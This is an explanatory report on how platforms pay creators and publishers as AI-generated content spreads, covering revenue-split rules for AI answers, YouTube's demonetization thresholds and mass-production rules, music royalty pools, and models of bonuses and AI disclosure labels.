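- **Indispensability.** Publishers join in random order, and the one who supplies the last missing block gets the whole payment. Each publisher's share is its average over all possible orders.

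Suppose an answer uses two blocks, one reporting a missile strike and one analyzing it. Publishers A, B, C and D all reported the strike, A first, and only E published an analysis.

| Publisher | Equal split | First publication | Indispensability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 50% | 5% |
| B, C and D | 12.5% each | 0% | 5% each |
| E | 50% | 50% | 80% |

E does so well under indispensability because nobody else can complete the answer.

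Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on answers to 1,974 real searches about the war between Iran and the United States, made within one hour on 28 June 2026. They classed 137 of the 1,375 publishers as premium, meaning established outlets with large newsgathering operations.

| | Equal split | First publication | Indispensability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium publishers' share of the money | 41.9% | 46.3–49.6% | 49.6% |
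| Share going to the 50 best-paid publishers | 50.1% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Contributing publishers paid nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |

The first-publication figure is a range because many articles had no exact publication time, and the researchers tried several ways of filling in the missing times. Even at the top of the range, premium publishers would get only about 18% more than under an equal split.

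An equal split would reward cheap copying. On average, 35 publishers carried each news fact that the answers cited, so the publisher that broke the story would get about 3% of the fact's value. A content farm could rewrite the same fact for a few cents and claim an equal share, reducing everyone else's.

Paying only the first publisher removes that incentive, but it depends on accurate timestamps. One specialist site ranked 95th under the equal split and fourth under first publication, probably because its recorded times were too early. The index also doesn't account for whether a claim is true. Someone who invents a fact will be the first to publish it, and would collect the full payment if an AI system cited it. Indispensability has a similar weakness, since a publisher can become indispensable by printing claims no one else is willing to print.

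Mobius and colleagues divide a pool of money without estimating its size. The $1.15 per thousand answers would replace display ad revenue, but a newspaper also loses the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber. Agarwal and Sen doubt that licensing payments can make up for that loss, and expect large publishers to negotiate better terms than small ones.

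## Payment rules as a control: thresholds, demonetization and royalty pools

AI companies are only starting to work out how to pay publishers, but YouTube has paid creators since 2007. A platform that pays creators can discourage slop by demonetizing videos, as well as by removing them or ranking them lower. Demonetization means withdrawing payment from a video or account that may stay online.

In the publishing formula (V × RPM / 1,000 > c + k), lower ranking reduces views, V, while demonetization reduces revenue per thousand views, RPM. Suppose a Short costs ten cents to make, gets 100,000 views and earns 40 cents per thousand, or $40. If YouTube ranks it lower and its views fall by three-quarters, it still earns $10, a hundred times its cost. If YouTube demonetizes it instead, it earns nothing but still gets 100,000 views, so viewers benefit only later, if the producer gives up.

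YouTube does less damage when it wrongly demonetizes a creator than when it wrongly removes their videos. The demonetized creator loses income but keeps the videos and the audience, and people who post for fun lose nothing. But demonetization doesn't affect income from sponsors, commissions or lessons, because that money doesn't pass through the platform's payment programme. The Arizona creator of the airport kangaroo, for example, relied on commissions.

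### The 2018 threshold

YouTube opened its Partner Program to almost everyone in 2012. By 2017 it required 10,000 lifetime views, which a channel could reach with as little as 83 hours of viewing. Large advertisers boycotted the site that year because their ads were appearing beside racist and anti-Semitic videos. In February 2018 YouTube raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year, partly so that its staff could check more channels by hand.

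YouTube also expelled existing members who did not meet the thresholds. It said that 99% of them had made less than $100 in the previous year and that 90% had made less than $2.50 in the last month.

*Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) measured what the expelled creators did next. The study covered 484 German channels that had between 900 and 1,200 subscribers when the rule changed. A channel with 980 subscribers is much like one with 1,020, except that only the second could go on earning, so the rule is the likely cause of any later difference in their behavior. The study left out channels within 10 subscribers of the threshold, in case some had scrambled to get over it, and found no significant differences between channels below and above it in the six months before the change.

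| Six months after the change | Effect of losing payment | Average for all 484 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Videos uploaded per month | −2.8 | 3.2 |
| Likes as a share of likes and dislikes | −4.8 points | 91% |
| Different keywords used per month | −25 | 42 |

The average in the last column includes the 80% of channels that had lost payment, so it understates how much the other channels uploaded. If losing payment had the same effect throughout the sample, it roughly halved output, from about 5.5 videos a month for channels that kept payment to about 2.7 for those that lost it.

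That is a large response to losing a few dollars a month. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think the creators also missed the recognition that came with being a partner. Channels with a longer history cut their uploads by 3.8 videos a month, while newer ones showed no clear change. Channels that made only mainstream videos, judged by their keywords, cut back more than niche channels, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that people who aim for the biggest audience care more about payment, and content farms are an extreme case.

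The evidence on quality is weaker. The drop in likes was only marginally significant, and likes are a crude measure. The study also covers only channels that were still active in late 2020, by which time 46% of the original group had gone. But it provides no evidence that the threshold improved the quality of these channels' videos. Most of the channels had nothing to do with the boycott and lost payment because they were small.

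### YouTube's rules on mass production

In July 2025 YouTube changed the name of its "repetitious content" rule to "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. It called this a minor update and said that such videos had never been eligible for payment. The test is whether an average viewer can clearly tell that a channel's videos differ from one another. A channel may use the same introduction in every video, but it may not earn money from slideshows with hardly any narration, or from AI videos made with generic templates and nothing of the creator's own added.

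Checking channels takes far less labour than checking videos. Creators upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube a day, so watching one minute of each would take about 42,000 people working eight-hour days. The programme has just over 3 million members, so checking each one for ten minutes once a year would take about 250 full-time reviewers. YouTube's reviewers look at a sample, such as a channel's newest and most viewed videos, along with titles and descriptions.

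If the sampled videos break the rule, YouTube can stop paying the whole channel. As with Google's Panda penalty, a batch of thin videos can cost the owner the income from the good ones. YouTube can also withhold unpaid earnings from violations, whereas a lower search ranking affects only future visits.

YouTube sometimes goes further and removes channels. In January 2026 it terminated 16, with a total of 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. Even if all 16 were among the slop channels Kapwing counted three months earlier, they accounted for only about 7% of those channels' views.

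In July 2026 YouTube renamed the rule again, to "generic or repetitive content", and divided it into three categories. The examples in the table come from Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026).

| Category | Examples | Applies only to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive | Characters who meet the same situation again and again with the same outcome | No |
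| Unsatisfying or off-putting | A series about animals in exaggerated peril, or realistic footage of a celebrity death that never happened | No |
| AI personas on sensitive topics | An AI "doctor" promoting remedies, or an AI "lawyer" giving advice | Yes |

A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the guidance, in effect from 16 July, was "not a new policy" and that the rules on payment had not changed. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) describes it as a tightening. YouTube may always have applied these standards internally, but the 2025 text dealt mainly with repetition and barely covered off-putting videos, so the owner of an animal-rescue channel could not easily have learned that shock was also a problem.

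Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said viewers of such videos don't want to return to the channel, "or maybe even the platform". He said that AI could help people make more good videos and that the company wanted to keep "content farming" out of the programme.

### Thresholds and volume

From February 2027, someone who posts Shorts will need 20 million views in 90 days to join the programme. At one Short a day, that is an average of about 222,000 views each, but at 30 a day it is only about 7,400. The TikTok account in the earlier example averaged 7,000, so a slightly busier account with the same average would qualify if every view counted.

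A threshold on an account's total views therefore favours volume, while a threshold on each item works against it, since a thousand videos with 900 views each earn nothing under TikTok's minimum of 1,000. But the per-item rule only slightly reduces the income of accounts that have hits. In the TikTok example, the 800 videos below the minimum would have earned $80 to $200 a month without it, while the account's other videos earned $1,180 to $2,950.

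Account thresholds make demonetization a stronger penalty. A blocked junk website is cheap to replace, but the owner of a demonetized YouTube channel would have to build a new audience. Making 30 Shorts a day for 90 days, or 2,700 videos, would cost $270 with narrated stills and nearly $13,000 with the cheapest video model in the TikTok example. YouTube also forbids owners from opening new channels to get around a penalty, and can terminate all their channels if they do.

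Smaller channels keep some ways to earn. YouTube says a channel can still sell memberships once it has 500 subscribers and either 3,000 qualified watch hours in a year or 3 million Shorts views in 90 days. Channels already in the YouTube Partner Program that fall below the new minimum for Shorts income will still earn from long videos.

### TikTok, X and Meta

TikTok bases payment on things that software can measure, such as a video's length and views. Its one-minute minimum raises the first-copy cost for people who use video models, and most of the AI videos that AI Forensics studied were too short to qualify.

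X counts only engagement from verified users. Verification requires a monthly fee, so anyone faking that engagement has to pay for each fake account. The rule does nothing about posts that provoke real users into replying.

Meta has concentrated on labels. According to *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), it has required them on AI-generated images since early 2024, and YouTube requires creators to disclose altered or synthetic footage. X has no such requirement. Labels don't determine who gets paid, however. Meta was still paying bonuses for AI-generated posts more than a year after it introduced labels.

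### Why musicians share a loss

Music streaming services usually put a share of their subscription income into a pool and divide it by plays. If the pool holds $1 million a month and listeners play 250 million tracks, a thousand plays earn $4, and a musician with a million plays receives $4,000. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they listen, so when AI tracks add plays, the same $1 million is divided among more plays and each one earns less.

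On an ad-funded service that pays for each play, extra plays bring in more ad money, so other musicians lose income only if they lose plays. The table shows the effect on the musician with a million plays, assuming that any lost plays come from all musicians equally.

| What happens | Fixed pool | Payment for each play |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| AI tracks attract 25 million extra plays | $3,636 | $4,000 |
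| AI tracks take 25 million plays from musicians | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| AI tracks take 25 million plays but receive no payment | $4,000 | $3,600 |

In the last row, the musicians divide the whole pool among 225 million plays, which raises the rate to $4.44 per thousand and makes up for the listeners they lost. Refusing to pay for AI tracks can therefore restore musicians' income from a pool, but not from advertising. Only plays dilute the pool, so a million generated songs that nobody hears don't reduce other musicians' income.

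This gives fraudsters a reason to have software play their own tracks. If the 25 million extra plays in the second row were fake, the fraudster would collect about $91,000. All of it would come out of other musicians' payments, because the service pays out the same million dollars either way.

Four services have responded in different ways, according to Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*:

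- **Deezer** labels fully AI-generated tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations and doesn't pay for fraudulent streams.
- **Spotify** labels AI-generated artists, restricts how often it recommends them, and pays no royalties on a track with fewer than 1,000 streams.
- **Tidal** first excluded fully AI-generated tracks from royalties. In November 2026 it announced that it would ban them from 9 December.
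- **YouTube** is excluding them from subscription payouts but will leave them online.

Spotify's minimum costs an obscure musician less than $4 a track at the rate in the example. An operator with 10,000 tracks and 900 streams on each loses $36,000. But an operator who uses bots to supply the streams can put the same 9 million on 9,000 tracks, 1,000 each, and collect the full amount.

YouTube announced its exclusion on 4 December 2026. Diab (2026) says in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the exclusion keeps more of what subscribers pay going to human artists. Flynn reports that the excluded tracks may still earn ad revenue. This fits the difference in the table, since ad revenue doesn't come out of a fixed pool. Musicians who use AI as an aid will still be eligible for payment.

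YouTube videos also earn money from subscriptions. YouTube puts 30% of its net income from Premium subscriptions into a pool for creators and shares it out according to subscribers' watch time and views. Creators receive 55% of the amount allocated to their long videos and 45% for Shorts. Makers of long videos can therefore receive at most $1.65 of every $10 in net subscription income. The December exclusion covers music tracks, so generated videos still dilute this pool if their channels remain in the programme.

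Shorts advertising falls between the two systems because creators share a pool, but the pool grows when more views produce more ads. Extra views dilute other creators' pay only to the extent that those views bring in less advertising than average.

### Wrongful demonetization

To exclude fully AI-generated tracks but pay for AI-assisted ones, YouTube has to tell them apart. Similar judgements about speech have already gone wrong. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, calls automated detectors deeply flawed and cites a man with ALS, a disease that can take away speech, who has a Neuralink brain implant and speaks with an AI voice. YouTube demonetized his channel, then apologised and restored the payments.

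Even a low error rate affects many people in a programme with 3 million members. Suppose 2% of members mass-produce videos and YouTube catches all of them, but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would demonetize 60,000 offenders and 29,400 other creators, so about a third of those demonetized would have done nothing wrong.

Human creators who never show their faces run a higher risk. Constantin reports that YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera, so faceless creators lose views as well as pay. YouTube was also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate videos as AI slop on a five-point scale. Viewers may judge this poorly, as the German newspaper's readers did with AI-made photographs.

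YouTube's written rules also put creators who don't show their faces at a disadvantage. Under its separate rule on reused material, YouTube may stop paying a creator if reviewers can't clearly tell that the creator made the videos. One of its examples of acceptable reuse is a video in which the creator appears on screen or explains what they added. Someone who narrates over archive footage may have done weeks of research, but that work is harder to show to a reviewer than a face is.

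### Getting round the rules

Creators have long looked for easy ways to meet thresholds. In 2018 some begged their fans to leave videos playing in the background, The Daily Beast reported. A hundred fans who did so for 40 hours each would have supplied all 4,000 hours that YouTube required. YouTube's *What are qualified watch hours and Shorts views* (2026), which covers its new thresholds, doesn't mention videos left playing with no one watching. It does exclude hours from deleted or private videos and from videos that people watched as ads, so a creator can't simply buy the hours through advertising.

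When reviewers check only a sample of a channel's videos, the channel could grow by posting junk and delete it before the review. YouTube forbids creators to build an audience with videos that break its rules and then delete or hide them. It also forbids fake views and subscribers. To enforce these rules, YouTube has to examine a channel's history as well as its current videos.

From February 2027 a channel must also stay active to remain in the programme, for example by collecting 1,000 hours of viewing in a year or 1 million Shorts views in 90 days, according to The Next Web's *YouTube just doubled the price of admission to its Partner Program*. This may remove dormant accounts that somebody could otherwise revive and fill with generated videos. But bulk producers will meet the requirement more easily than a documentary maker who publishes once a year.

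### Paying a bonus without detecting AI

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes that a platform pay a fixed bonus for any item that earns more than a set amount, without having to determine who or what made it.

The model concerns variety rather than quality. Each creator can either make something in their own style, at a cost, or use an AI tool for nothing and accept whatever style comes out. The tool produces some styles too often and others too rarely. What a creator earns from an item is

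creator's share × (number of viewers who want that style / number of items in that style)^α

where α (alpha), between 0 and 1, determines how sharply crowding reduces earnings. Suppose 100 people want pictures of golden retrievers and 100 want Shiba Inus, and the platform has 400 retriever pictures but only 25 of Shibas. At α = 0.5, each retriever picture brings in 0.5 units of revenue and each Shiba picture 2. A bonus for every picture above 1.5 goes to the Shibas, without anybody checking how the pictures came about. It encourages people to draw Shibas by hand, because the AI tool would probably give them another retriever.

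In a simulation with a poorly trained AI tool, a well-chosen bonus raised the platform's profit by about 3% after subtracting the cost of the bonuses. A lower threshold for the bonus attracted more handmade work and more revenue, but the extra bonuses cost more than the added revenue.

The gain grew when Chaimanowong repeated the simulation over ten rounds and trained each new AI model on the previous round's content. Without a bonus, the content gradually narrowed towards a middle style that few viewers wanted. With the best bonus, profit in the tenth round was 14% higher.

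None of the bonuses removed AI content entirely. If the AI tool is good enough, the platform does best to pay no bonus. In one example, where the tool undersupplies half of all styles, a bonus is worthwhile if the tool supplies those styles at 20% or 30% of the rate viewers want. At 40%, the bonus costs the platform more than it gains.

Chaimanowong also proves that, under fairly mild conditions, this simple rule earns the platform as much as a rule that considers how likely AI was to have produced each item, so even a perfect detector would add little.

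The proof assumes that each creator makes one item and has no control over its style. Slop producers make hundreds and copy whatever has already succeeded. The 10 hits among the TikTok account's 900 videos would clear almost any threshold, so its owner would collect the bonus too. The scheme also rewards items that earn a lot, and a report on a council meeting never will. The scheme would work better in a market like stock images, where buyers want many different pictures, than in a feed dominated by a few viral formats.

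### When to require a label

Wu and colleagues ask when a platform should make creators disclose their use of AI. A creator in their model has three choices, with these profits:

by hand = (1 − r) − c

AI with a label = (1 − r) × f × v − δc

AI without a label = (1 − r) × [β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v] − δc

Here r is the platform's share of revenue, c is the cost of working by hand, and δ (delta) is the fraction of that cost that remains with AI. AI work has quality v, compared with 1 for handmade work. Viewers who see an AI label value the work at only a fraction f of its quality, and f differs between creators, perhaps because viewers mind AI more in news than in cartoons. The platform detects hidden AI use with probability β (beta). A creator it catches pays a penalty p and loses further trust, k.

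Suppose AI work is as good as handmade work (v = 1) and costs a fifth as much (δ = 0.2). The other values come from the paper's charts: r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8.

| Value that viewers see in labelled AI work (f) | By hand | AI, hidden, no penalty | AI, hidden, penalty of 0.3 | AI, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
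| 90% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Without a penalty, the first two creators hide their use of AI. With a penalty of 0.3, the first works by hand and the second labels their AI use. The third labels theirs with or without the penalty. By the paper's formula, 0.3 is also close to the most profitable penalty for the platform.

As AI work improves, the platform does best to reduce its penalty and eventually drop it, because strict enforcement drives away content that viewers would have liked. Wu and colleagues conclude that mandatory disclosure benefits the platform only if both the quality of AI work and the savings from using it are moderate. In the model, disclosure always reduces creators' total profit. It raises the average quality of their work if AI work is worse than handmade work, and lowers it if AI work is better.

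In the model, each creator publishes one item and all AI work has the same quality, so a label can't distinguish a careful animation from a mass-produced cat-rescue video. YouTube's rule on templates tries to make this distinction, even if its reviewers sometimes get it wrong. The model may also explain why labels currently have limited effect. Most of the AI posts that AI Forensics studied on TikTok carried no label, as one would expect if few people who hid their use of AI were penalized.

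### Evidence on output

The 2018 threshold is the best evidence that a payment rule can change how much people upload, but it reduced the output of small, mostly harmless channels. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the channels that had alarmed advertisers. They did find that mainstream channels reacted more strongly, which gives some reason to expect that demonetization would discourage people who post only for money.

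The evidence on the newer rules is thinner. Kapwing still found slop channels three months after YouTube clarified its rule on mass production, so the clarification hadn't eliminated them. But Kapwing had no count from before July 2025 for comparison, and it couldn't tell which channels YouTube was paying. The 16 terminations show that YouTube can remove popular slop, but not whether the channels' owners stopped making it.

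Tidal's experience suggests that withholding payment isn't enough to keep generated songs off a single service. Tidal had already excluded fully AI-generated tracks from royalties, yet Kotzer's article links to a report that the ban means deleting 29 million songs. Many of them may have been uploaded before the exclusion. Musicians also commonly use distributors that send a track to many services at once, so someone who uploads generated songs for Spotify's royalties has no reason to leave Tidal out. YouTube's payment rules have more influence over what people make because its audience is far larger.

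A better test will be possible in February 2027, when channels with slightly fewer than 10 million Shorts views in 90 days will lose their Shorts income and similar channels just above the threshold will keep it. Researchers could compare the two groups as Abou El-Komboz and colleagues did, this time separating accounts that post generated videos in bulk from the rest. The comparison will be harder than in 2018 because creators can cross the threshold in either direction from one month to the next.
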